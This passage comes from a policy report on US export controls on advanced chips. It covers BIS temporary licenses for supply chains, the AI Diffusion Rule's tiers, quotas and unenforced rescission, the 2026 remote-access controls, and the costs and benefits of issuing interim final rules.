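Tom's Hardware reports that the earlier date applied to "Nvidia and other companies", but the passage it quotes from the filing concerns only Nvidia. If other chipmakers received no such notice, they could keep shipping comparable chips until November 16, as long as the older controls did not cover those chips.

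## How did temporary licenses keep supply chains running?

BIS's new controls covered some work the agency had not meant to stop, such as testing chips in China for customers elsewhere or buying machine parts from a Chinese workshop. BIS let much of this work continue under temporary general licenses, which any qualifying company could use, and under private letters to individual companies. The last temporary licenses were due to run until December 31, 2026, but by May 2026 their text was no longer in the regulations.

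### Chips that only passed through China

A company might have a chip made in Taiwan, send it to a plant in China for testing, and sell it in Europe. From October 21, 2022, sending an advanced chip to China required a license even if nobody there was going to use it.

The first temporary general license took effect the same day and ran until April 7, 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security meant it to permit "specific, limited manufacturing activities in China" for items to be used elsewhere. A later Census Bureau notice, *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65* (2024), lists the activities as integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution. The license covered the newly controlled chips, the computers containing them, and related software and technology. It was not available to companies headquartered in China or any other country in Country Groups D:1, D:5 or E,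 which list restricted destinations.

In its October 2023 equipment rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the license had helped with the initial transition but that only a "small set of companies" had used it. These companies made advanced chips and related items, and had obtained other permissions before the license expired. The bureau therefore did not intend to bring it back.

Yet the chip rule published the same day created another temporary license for advanced chips. An amendment note in *Part 736* of the EAR, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept these licenses, shows the addition. By December 2024, and possibly from the start, the new license allowed the same six activities as the old one. BIS may have needed it because the chip rule extended the license requirement to many more countries. A company that tested chips in Vietnam, for example, now had the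 same problem as companies testing in China a year earlier.

### Letters to individual companies

The first license did not help companies that made chipmaking machines. These American and allied toolmakers bought parts in China. The October 2022 control on building chipmaking machines there also covered goods sent to the toolmakers' suppliers, such as a workshop making brackets for a toolmaker in California.

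BIS later agreed that the license had been too narrow to deal with this and other unintended effects. It had handled some of them through one-year authorization letters to individual companies. The agency called the letters a "short-term bridge" and said it had since issued ordinary licenses for other supply-chain problems.

According to comments on the October 2022 rule, multinationals with chip factories in China wanted more lasting relief than the letters offered. So did companies that employed Chinese nationals to develop or produce chipmaking equipment and could need a license to share technology with those employees.

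BIS did not name the recipients in its rules. SK hynix and TSMC each said in October 2022 that they had received one-year authorizations for their plants in China. News outlets reported that month that Samsung had received a similar one. The number of toolmakers that received letters is not public.

BIS probably stayed silent because an order in Part 736 bars public disclosure of information about license applications, "as well as related information", without the Secretary of Commerce's approval. The order does not mention the letters specifically.

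The secrecy may have added to the confusion about what each permission covered. One commenter credited "the TGL" with preventing major disruption and asked BIS to extend it for at least a year so that companies could build capacity outside China. BIS concluded that the commenter meant the letters. Another complained that companies had caused delays by stopping work in China that the rule did not list. BIS replied that it regretted any pause in unrestricted work and encouraged companies to ask when unsure.

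### The October 2023 replacement

Many commenters wanted longer and more permanent relief than the letters provided, and one asked for letters valid for two years. BIS agreed that longer permissions were needed. It created a public license for toolmakers, which ran from November 17, 2023, to December 31, 2025, to give them time to find suppliers outside arms-embargoed countries or apply for individual licenses.

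The temporary license covered items that the Commerce Control List controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. By themselves, those controls require a license for only a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. More sensitive items still needed individual licenses. BIS had already exempted EAR99 goods, which are less strictly controlled, when it narrowed the control on making chipmaking equipment.

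The recipient also had to be making parts, components or equipment on instructions from a US company or one based in a partner country listed in Country Groups A:5 and A:6. The license did not apply if a company from Macau or a D:5 country owned a majority of the company giving the instructions.

Suppose an Oregon toolmaker pays a workshop in Suzhou to build modules to the toolmaker's design, and sends the workshop a power supply controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. The license covers that shipment. If the workshop wants the same power supply for a Chinese toolmaker's module, the license does not apply, because a Chinese company is directing the work. It also does not apply if the workshop is on the Entity List or BIS's Military End-User List, or if the exporter knows of another prohibited use.

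The toolmaker and the workshop must each keep a record of the instructions, including a list of everyone who received them. BIS expected only 11 companies to need to keep these records, which suggests a small group of users, though each could have had many suppliers. The passage giving this estimate also says the record-keeping requirement would end on August 1, 2024, but the regulation itself contains no such date.

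The new license lasted about as long as commenters had requested, but it did not help everyone who had asked for relief. It lifted only the control on making chipmaking equipment, so foreign-owned chip factories in China could not use it to buy machines for their own production lines. BIS told companies that wanted long-term predictability to apply for individual licenses or for changes to their status as "validated end users".

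BIS kept an existing exemption from the license requirement for listed chipmaking machines and their technology. The requirement did not apply when a company shared that technology with foreign employees, including Chinese employees. But BIS asked companies how removing the exemption would affect them, so they could not assume it was permanent.

### Foreign-owned factories in China

A validated end user is a customer that BIS has approved in advance, so that suppliers can send it specified items without a separate license for each shipment. In October 2023 BIS broadened this status for Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China to include the chipmaking equipment they needed, which gave them a longer-lasting permission than a one-year letter. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would revoke the status of both companies' plants, including a Dalian factory that SK hynix had bought from Intel.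 The revocations took effect on December 31, 2025, after which suppliers needed licenses. BIS said it intended to approve licenses for running the existing factories but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology.

### The December 2024 extension

In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the toolmakers' license by a year, to December 31, 2026. It said it wanted to avoid disrupting chip supply chains and had discussed the matter with industry. It also broadened the license to cover some of the equipment and high-bandwidth memory that the rule newly controlled.

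| Items | What the license allowed | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons | Making equipment and parts for US and allied companies | December 31, 2026 |
| Some newly controlled chipmaking equipment, software and technology | Same | December 31, 2026 |
| Advanced chips and computers | Testing, assembly and similar work for customers outside restricted countries | December 31, 2025 |
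| High-bandwidth memory | Same, with wider permission for some finished products | December 31, 2026 |

BIS let the license for advanced chips end in 2025 because it judged that the affected companies no longer needed it. They had new licenses, and BIS had expanded the validated end-user program.

High-bandwidth memory received an extra permission because some of it goes into consumer electronics. Once a manufacturer built the memory into a product that the license did not list, that product could be used anywhere, subject to any other controls. If the manufacturer built it into a listed advanced chip or computer, the finished item still had to go to a customer outside the restricted countries.

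BIS described the temporary licenses for the newly controlled equipment and memory as lasting one year, but they ran for about two years from the rule's effective date. By comparison, the rule's savings clause covered only goods already on their way to a port on January 6, 2025, and companies had to complete those shipments by February 3.

Companies could use these licenses without applying to BIS, but they had to enter the code C65 in the government's electronic export filing system. The Census Bureau's instructions for the code, in *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65*, could have confused exporters. They gave the correct expiry date for the advanced chip license, December 31, 2025, but cited the paragraph for toolmakers' items, whose license expired a year later.

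### A license missing from the regulations

In an online version current to November 28, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736* has only the word "Reserved" where these licenses used to be.

The likely cause is the instruction in the October 2023 equipment rule to delete the whole paragraph on January 1, 2026. BIS appears not to have canceled the deletion when it extended the toolmakers' license in December 2024 and added others lasting until the end of 2026. If so, three of the four permissions in the table disappeared from the regulations a year early.

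A May 2026 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736—General Orders* supports this explanation. The paragraph is missing from that copy, but the list of amendments includes no 2026 rule that could have removed it. Another license in the supplement, for technology used to make a newer type of transistor, still refers to a list of items in the missing paragraph. BIS would probably have corrected that reference if it had deliberately abolished the licenses, though it may have noticed the deletion later and decided not to reverse it.

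After the deletion, a toolmaker that had read only the December 2024 rule would have thought it could keep supplying its Chinese workshop throughout 2026, but the current regulations no longer contained a license that allowed this. An individual license would have been safer, but the company would have had to apply for one and wait.

It is unclear whether BIS still honored the licenses after the deletion. Even if it did, they expire on December 31, 2026, and the November text does not renew them.

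## What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule?

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, announced on May 13 that it would not enforce it, and removed most of it on November 19, 2026, through another interim final rule. That later rule also put new controls on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

### What the rule required

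BIS applied the rule's worldwide license requirement for advanced chips on different terms to different countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes three groups of destinations, which came to be known as tiers:

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A license exception let companies based in these places receive chips there with practically no restrictions.
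- **Tier 2** was most of the world, including India, Poland and Singapore. Exports there generally needed a license, and BIS set a quota for each country.
- **Tier 3** was China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The existing restrictions continued.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. Each Tier 2 country could receive 790 million TPP, after which BIS would deny further applications by default. That quota equaled about 50,000 advanced chips, based on the White House's estimate that 1,700 such chips had about 26.9 million TPP.

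Tier 2 buyers could get chips outside the quota in several ways. A license exception for small orders let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. Another exception covered chips that private companies needed to develop, make or store such products. Operators of large data centers could also apply for advance approval. "Universal" approval was for companies from Tier 1 countries, which could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside Tier 1 and had to keep each Tier 2 country's share below 7%. "National" approval was also open to companies from Tier 2 countries and allowed computing power equivalent to up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027.

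The control on model weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS would presume denial for most license applications, though Tier 1 users also had an exception to this control. The control did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

### One deadline for comments and compliance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the public 120 days to comment on the AI Diffusion Rule and exporters the same 120 days to prepare. Both periods ended on May 15, 2025, although goods already in transit that day had until June 16 to arrive. In the preamble, BIS reasoned that because the rule put new worldwide requirements on a fast-moving industry, companies should be able to study it and comment before they had to comply.

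This gave exporters more time than the October 2022 rule, which they had to follow before the comment deadline. But it left BIS no time to read the last comments and change the rule before companies had to comply. Companies also had to spend those four months preparing for requirements that BIS might drop in response to their comments. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) filed its comment on April 15, a month early, to give officials time to act on it.

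President Trump took office five days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, so nearly the whole comment period fell under a new administration, led by officials who had not written the rule.

### What the critics said

The first complaints were about procedure. On the day BIS released the rule, trade associations wrote to President Biden that the agency had issued it without first proposing it or consulting industry and academia, according to a copy of the letter posted by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025). That morning, the Semiconductor Industry Association said in its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that it was "deeply disappointed" by a policy shift of this size.

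BIS had written that the rule would not affect most AI technology. SIA disagreed in its formal comment, saying the rule also reached older chips and servers already in use in gaming, education and agriculture.

SIA was especially critical of the quotas. Every Tier 2 country had the same quota, so India could receive no more than Luxembourg. A replacement for a broken chip could count as added computing power. SIA expected companies to apply early and for more than they needed, partly to block competitors. It also warned that a single large cloud company could use up a country's quota.

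The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had partly answered that last point. It explained on its page about the rule that chips for data center operators with advance approval would not count against the country's quota, so a large cloud company with approval would not use any of it. SIA would presumably have replied with its other complaint, that the approvals concentrated the market in a few large companies at the expense of smaller American ones.

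SIA also asked why BIS had drawn up a new list of trusted countries when Country Groups A:5 and A:6 already existed. It complained that Tier 2 included "more than twenty" NATO allies. The number was 19, including Poland and Czechia, since 13 of NATO's 32 members were in Tier 1. SIA could find no explanation for treating these allies as less trustworthy.

Other problems arose from the Foundry rule, published a day later, under which BIS presumes that many advanced chips are controlled. Chips often pass through several countries during production. SIA pointed out that the same unfinished chips could count against a quota at each stop, so countries with chip factories or packaging plants would exceed their quotas without gaining any computing power. If the designer was not on BIS's approved list, the factory could not rely on the designer's figures and would have no way to work out how much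 of the quota a shipment used.

The exceptions also had gaps. The one for chip production did not cover repair or maintenance, because the EAR count these as "use" rather than "production". The small-order limit was fixed while chips were getting faster. Some SIA members had seen their products' TPP nearly quadruple in two years, so the same limit would soon cover far fewer chips.

A comment published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, focused on AI models. Its author argued that limits on spreading models would hurt the US lead because American developers need users around the world to generate the data for their research.

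### What supporters answered

The AI developer Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and strengthen it. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (April 29, 2025) warned that a delay would give China time to smuggle in chips through third countries. This was the best argument for a worldwide requirement, because a license requirement for China does little to stop a buyer in an uncontrolled country from ordering chips and sending them to China.

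Anthropic and SIA also disagreed about what customers in Tier 2 would do if they could not easily buy American chips. SIA thought they would turn to other suppliers, and cited the overseas expansion of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. Anthropic thought the Chinese products were too far behind. By its figures, Huawei's newest AI chip delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only about 20% of the units made of an earlier Huawei chip were free of defects. Anthropic also said the software for Chinese chips was years behind.

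If Anthropic was right, American companies would have lost fewer customers to the quotas than SIA feared. But some customers might accept a worse chip in return for a reliable supply, and neither filing gave evidence of how many would. Both organizations also had a commercial interest in the answer, since SIA's members sell chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers that want to buy them.

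Anthropic also cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 the computing power used for training had grown about fivefold a year among American developers and threefold among Chinese developers. Anthropic took this as a sign that export controls were working. However, the Chinese slowdown began about a year before the October 2022 rule, so that rule cannot have started it. Even if the controls on China contributed later, the comparison is little evidence of what quotas for Poland or India would have added.

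### How BIS withdrew the rule

On May 7, 2025, the White House budget office's regulatory review office announced that it had received a notice from BIS rescinding the rule. Comments on the rule were not due for another eight days. The announcement date comes from a blog post published the next day, Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025).

BIS announced its decision on May 13 in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Despite the headline, the rule had not yet been formally rescinded. BIS planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement later. Until then, Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

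BIS's reasons were that the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

People were still sending in comments when BIS abandoned the rule. *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, is dated May 14, the day after the announcement. Much of the filing addresses export control policy in general, including how controls might support a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development, so it had some use beyond the abandoned rule.

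The government's spring 2025 list of rulemakings included an entry titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", according to the *Federal Register* record from the Bureau of Industry and Security. But no repeal appeared for 18 months.

### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

Law firms described the rule's status differently. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described it as rescinded. Baker McKenzie wrote that BIS had "initiated" a rescission, Reed Smith wrote that BIS had announced an intent to rescind, and WilmerHale described the controls as paused. The more cautious descriptions were closer to the legal position because a press release does not amend the EAR. BIS could also have withdrawn its instruction to enforcement staff as quickly as it gave it.

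Before January 2025, an American company could sell 5,000 advanced AI chips to a Polish data center without a license. In July, under the regulations as they now read, the same sale required a license or advance approval for the buyer, because the order was about three times the small-order limit. BIS had said in a press release that it would not enforce this requirement, so the company could reasonably ship anyway, but it would have had only that press release to show that the sale was permitted.

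It was less clear whether the older license requirements still applied. BIS had to restore the country-based requirement in November 2026, which implies that the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced it in the text. If BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement and the old one was gone, it is not obvious what legal basis remained for requiring a license to ship to Saudi Arabia. The advice at the time was to act as though the old requirement still applied. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* told clients that the earlier controls on China, Russia and certain Middle Eastern countries remained. It also noted that BIS had not specifically addressed what would happen to the control on model weights.

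Morrison Foerster wrote in its analysis of the November 2026 rule that it had been unclear since May 2025 whether parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that codified earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that advanced AI chips needed a license if the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement might have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, and that Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed. BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule roughly 18 months before the confirmation, so the dispute may be connected to the rule, but the timing does not show that the unenforced rule caused a gap, or that there was one.

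BIS kept amending the same regulations in the meantime. On January 15, 2026, ten months before the formal repeal, it published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a final rule that changed three of the ten parts of the EAR that the AI Diffusion Rule had amended.

### What exporters were told to do meanwhile

BIS issued three guidance documents with the May 2025 announcement, and law firms advised exporters to build them into their compliance programs.

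In one document, BIS warned that a company might need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train AI models for companies from China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who supported such training might also need a license. In another document, BIS presumed that the makers of Chinese AI chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, had broken US export rules. Anyone who used these chips without BIS's permission therefore risked a violation too, even outside the United States.

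The last was a list of warning signs that a buyer might divert chips, such as a customer that had never bought advanced chips before October 2022 or would not say where its parent company was. Morrison Foerster recommended checking who owned each customer, visiting data centers or hiring an independent auditor, and having customers state in writing how they would use the chips.

None of these documents was a regulation, but ignoring them was risky because BIS said that poor checks could count against a company in an enforcement case. So in mid-2025, BIS evidently meant to use its informal guidance, although it had promised not to enforce the detailed regulation.

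### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the replacement on November 15, 2026, and published it on November 19. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, whom Dille described as Nvidia's former chief executive. The scandal may have affected the timing, but BIS had been promising a replacement for a year and a half.

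The rule ended the worldwide license requirement, the country quotas and the control on model weights. Gayed lists further deletions, including the license exceptions for Tier 1 countries and small orders and the system of advance approvals for data centers. Gayed describes this as the repeal of the entire AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster found that BIS kept two parts: the exception for chip production and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which brings many foreign-made chips under the EAR.

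BIS then restored the older country-based license requirement and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. In the five new countries, companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Gayed says are monthly.

The table shows how this affected a large order of the most tightly controlled AI chips. It assumes that the buyer belongs to a company from the country named and does not rent out computing power to Chinese companies.

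| Buyer | Before January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No license | License exception | No license |
| Polish company in Poland | No license | License under a quota, or advance approval | No license |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | No license | License under a quota, or advance approval | License |
| American company in Singapore | No license | License under a quota, or advance approval | No license, but the exporter must report |
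| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | License | License under a quota, or advance approval | License |
| Chinese company in China | License | License | License |

BIS returned Poland to its pre-2025 status. A Singaporean company now faces a license requirement much like the one in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, but without a quota. The new rule therefore met SIA's objections about NATO allies and quotas, but still required licenses for some of the countries that the earlier rule had newly covered.

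### Renting chips across borders

The largest addition concerned remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may be able to rent time on one in Malaysia. The government's earlier position dates to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*).

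The new control keeps part of that position because it regulates the chips rather than the rental. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. At the White House's 2025 rate, that is roughly 760 advanced chips. Data centers that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. BIS will review applications case by case.

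A data center may also need a license if it starts renting out that much computing power after the chips have arrived. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because it did not consider them the same kind of security threat.

The rule took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments and a 30-day savings clause for some shipments already on their way. Data centers that were already serving covered customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue, or they will "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies on time could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. Comments close on January 19, which leaves BIS 29 days to consider them before the deadline. Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of these existing arrangements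 "contestable", and suggested that companies consider using the comment period to raise concerns.

In the summary and the opening of the background section of the rule repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security presents the repeal as formalizing the decision it announced in May 2025 and does not mention the 67 comments on the original rule. The bureau also gave the repeal its own docket and rulemaking number, so it is filed separately from those comments.

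### What ended the rule

The comments probably did not drive BIS's decision to rescind the rule. BIS had sent its rescission notice to the White House by May 7, before the comment deadline, and its announcement did not refer to any comments. Early filings such as SIA's could have had some influence, and BIS's complaint about burdens on companies resembles what SIA wrote. But critics had been making the same argument in public since January, so officials could have heard it without reading the comments.

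There is much stronger evidence that the change of administration led to the decision to drop the rule. In the May 2025 announcement, Kessler said the new administration rejected its predecessor's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies". Three days after taking office, President Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The comment period also gave the new officials a convenient chance to drop the rule before anyone had to comply with it.

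Still, the same officials kept the December 2024 rule and the Foundry rule, which BIS had also issued in the Biden administration's last weeks, and they tightened the Foundry rule in November 2026. Dislike of Biden-era rules therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted more friendly countries and put more sales at risk than the other two, so pressure from industry and foreign governments probably mattered as well.

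Industry's opposition is well documented in its own letters and filings, but the evidence of foreign governments' opposition is mostly secondhand. Morrison Foerster reported in January 2025 that European Union officials feared losing access to chips, and later that BIS had acted amid protests from partners and allies. BIS's own remark about countries with "second-tier status" is better evidence, because it shows that the agency at least wanted to be seen responding to those governments' complaint.

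Several news outlets noted that the announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates, where the two governments announced a large AI data center campus. The project reportedly involved hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, several times a Tier 2 country's quota of roughly 50,000. The quota could have been an obstacle to the deal, although advance approvals might have allowed some of the chips outside it, and the Emirates had already needed licenses since 2023. BIS did not mention the deal when it explained its decision.

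## What is gained and lost by acting first and asking afterward?

An interim final rule keeps buyers from stocking up before a control begins, but BIS learns about the rule's mistakes only after companies have started to comply. Neither effect is well measured. BIS has defended acting quickly without estimating how many purchases this prevented, and companies that stopped work mostly described their losses without giving figures.

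### The case for speed

A license requirement applies only to exports that have not happened yet. If a machine reaches a Chinese factory the day before a control begins, the factory can keep using it. Buyers would learn from a published draft what to order and roughly how long they had.

BIS was still giving this reason in 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) that BIS issued the October 2022 and October 2023 rules as interim final rules to avoid stockpiling and for other national security and foreign policy reasons.

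When BIS defended itself in October 2023, it discussed a six-month delay, but the timeline of its own rules suggests a longer one. More than 13 months passed between the release of the October 2022 rule and the day the revised text took effect. If BIS had issued the first text as a proposal and followed the same schedule, the controls would have begun that much later. BIS might have worked faster with no controls in force. But Seidenfeld (2024), a law review article on this trade-off, notes that the comment process has become protracted since 1946, and that the public doesn't get a rule's benefits until the process ends.

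How much a buyer could gain from those months depends on the product. Buyers can store high-bandwidth memory until a chip designer needs it, but a chipmaking machine needs spare parts and servicing, and the October 2022 rule restricted both at advanced factories. A stockpiled machine would therefore have been worth less than a buyer would expect from its price, unless the factory had also stockpiled parts. Sellers' production capacity also limits how much buyers can stockpile.

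The fear of stockpiling does little to explain why the limits on US persons took effect within five days. A factory might have hurried an installation before then, but it could not stockpile an American engineer's future repairs. BIS would have to rely on its other security reasons to justify acting that quickly.

### How strong is the evidence of stockpiling?

The clearest case of a rush to ship before a rule took effect is Nvidia's reported push to deliver some of its 2024 orders ahead of the October 2023 chip rule. The $5 billion of Chinese orders reportedly at risk is a poor estimate of how much Chinese buyers could have stockpiled, since Nvidia probably could not have built and shipped all those chips in a month. Still, a month's warning was apparently enough to start a rush. The government then moved up the effective date for Nvidia, which showed that it could stop one company's rush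 without withdrawing the notice it had given everyone else.

Two broader tests of BIS's argument would be China's imports of chipmaking machines in 2023, before BIS revised the equipment controls, and its purchases of high-bandwidth memory in 2024, before the December rule. GAO did not assess whether the rules achieved their aims, and it reported the argument without figures for either test, so the size of any stockpile remains an open question in this report.

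Import totals alone would not show whether Chinese buyers stockpiled because they expected a new American control. A rise in machine imports in 2023 might reflect fear of the next American rule, a rush to buy before Japan's controls began that July, or new factories for older chips that Chinese companies would have built anyway. Demand for AI chips could likewise have raised memory purchases even if buyers expected no control. A sudden fall after the control began would prove little, since the control itself would cause one. It would help to know whether Chinese buyers ordered more than their factories used, or increased their purchases faster than buyers elsewhere who had no reason to expect a control.

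BIS also lost some of the element of surprise in January 2023, when it said publicly that another rule would answer the comments on the first. A buyer in China could then expect changes, but would have had to guess which machines or chips BIS would add. Keeping the technical details secret can therefore still be useful after the general policy is known.

### How much warning did exporters have?

Many commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the breadth of the October 2022 rule had surprised them. BIS replied that the government had often raised concerns about China's military modernization. It said it had specifically signaled more controls in speeches at its 2022 annual conference and other public events.

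According to GAO, another signal came in September 2022, when the National Security Advisor said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, instead of staying only a couple of generations ahead as it had before. BIS told GAO that these remarks were a preview of the October rule, which it had begun developing that spring.

This defense is hard to reconcile with the argument about stockpiling. If the speeches were clear enough for American exporters to prepare, Chinese buyers could have acted on them too. Speeches too vague to help the buyers were probably also too vague for an exporter to work out which of its products would need a license. BIS can reasonably say that it announced the direction of its policy, but companies learn much more from a draft rule.

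### Work that stopped

The harm from that missing detail is clearest in a comment from a company that supplied China with parts, software and technology for making crystal pullers. These machines grow the ingots that manufacturers slice into wafers. The company told BIS that its engineers had instructions to stop all operations, and that its supply-chain staff had no work because every export was on hold. It said its existence depended on getting a license.

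The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had authorized some transactions of this type by letter when companies asked. Because of confidentiality requirements, it could not confirm whether this company had received a letter. It added that the letters reflected a policy of aiming the control at China's own equipment makers.

The company was right that the rule restricted this work. But in October 2023 BIS limited the control to "front-end" machines, which work on wafers. A crystal puller is used before there is a wafer, so the company's exports seem to have fallen outside the narrower control, at least until BIS removed the front-end limit in December 2024. If the company had been able to comment on a draft, BIS could have considered the problem before the engineers stopped work, though it might still have decided to restrict them.

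Another commenter complained that the government had disrupted supply chains by forcing companies to end "non-listed activities" already under way in China. BIS replied that it "regrets" any pause in work that the rule did not restrict. But the first temporary general license permitted only listed activities, so the commenter may have meant work that the license left out and the rule did restrict. BIS's reply therefore does not establish how much lawful work companies stopped by mistake.

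A third comment explains why such mistakes are likely. To be safe, a supplier that cannot tell whether a Chinese factory makes advanced chips must either abandon the sale or apply for a license. It may lose the customer while it waits, even if the sale turns out not to have needed a license. BIS shared the concern but expected the problem to shrink, because over-compliance with its earlier controls on military end users had fallen considerably once it published guidance. It gave no numbers for that decline.

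GAO heard similar accounts. It interviewed representatives of four chip companies, an outside lawyer hired by companies, and two industry associations, and it reviewed BIS's summaries of 145 comments on the three main rules. Some companies had stopped exporting until they understood what was allowed. One with a plant in China struggled to make sure its suppliers knew what they could still send. GAO found no clear agreement about which problem was worst, and some interviewees said BIS had become better at handling the problems. GAO interviewed too few people to show how common the stoppages were.

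Haste can also weaken the controls. After the 2022 rule, companies designed slightly slower chips that fell below its thresholds, and BIS rewrote the thresholds a year later. Critics of a draft might have pointed out that the thresholds were easy to design around. But chip companies were best placed to notice this and had a commercial reason to keep quiet, and a draft would have given their designers an earlier start on such chips.

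### What other agencies do with late comments

BIS can skip the proposal more freely than most agencies. Others that do so usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act's "good cause" exception, which applies when prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reviews the cases in which courts have accepted or rejected such claims. BIS does not have to claim good cause because it has its own statutory exemption.

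Agencies often ask for comments afterward, however. GAO has counted what happened next in two studies, *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) and *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Both cover "major" rules, generally those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million.

| | GAO, 2012 | GAO, 2026 | BIS chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules issued | 2003–2010 | January 2013–January 2025 | October 2022–January 2025 |
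| Rules counted | 77 issued without a proposal, on which agencies asked for comments | 116 interim final rules issued without a proposal | 8 interim final rules |
| What followed | A follow-up rule for 51 (66%) | A final rule for 52 (45%) | No final rule apparent |
| Result | Agencies changed the text of 31 | Agencies addressed comments on 49 | Long written answers for the October 2022 rule only |

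The drop from 66% to 45% does not show that agencies became less responsive. Only the earlier study left out rules whose content the agency had no discretion to change. The later study also covers the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Small Business Administration alone issued 30 interim rules for a single loan program. Agencies may have had little reason to finalize emergency rules once the emergency was over.

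In the 2012 study, agencies had received comments on at least 15 of the 26 rules for which they never issued a follow-up rule. One of the 15, which defined a pre-existing medical condition for a health insurance program, drew 4,627 comments. When agencies did follow up, they changed the text in 31 of 51 cases (61%), most often because of comments. The Department of Homeland Security dropped two provisions on air cargo screening almost two years after imposing them. But agencies are probably more likely to issue a follow-up rule when they already see something to fix, so the 61% may overstate how often comments would change a rule if agencies answered every comment.

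*Open Minds and Harmless Errors* (Hickman and Thomson, 2016) also reports that agencies followed up in most cases and often made changes, but it appears to restate GAO's 2012 results rather than provide an independent measurement.

The October 2022 rule would do well in the 2012 study, since BIS answered the comments and changed the text, but it would count as unfinished in the 2026 study because the rules that followed it were also interim. BIS's later chip rules resemble the 64 rules in the 2026 study that had no final version. While the AI Diffusion Rule was awaiting repeal, the trade law firm Barnes, Richardson & Colburn reported that BIS planned a final rule on the interim supercomputer and equipment controls and would draw on the earlier comments. BIS has apparently not issued one.

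In *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (December 2024), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies allow at least 30 days for comments on an interim final rule, and in most cases at least 60. It also recommended that they then publish a final rule that answers every significant comment and keeps, changes or withdraws the interim text.

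ACUS wrote these recommendations for rules that depend on good cause, so they apply to BIS only by analogy. BIS does fairly well on the first point, having allowed roughly two months or more for comment on its main chip rules, though only 25 days for the April 2024 corrections. It has not followed ACUS's advice for the end of the process.

### Ways to ask earlier

People in the industry told GAO that BIS should go back to issuing proposed rules. BIS officials said they might keep issuing updates as interim final rules. Several options lie between those positions, and BIS has already tried some of them.

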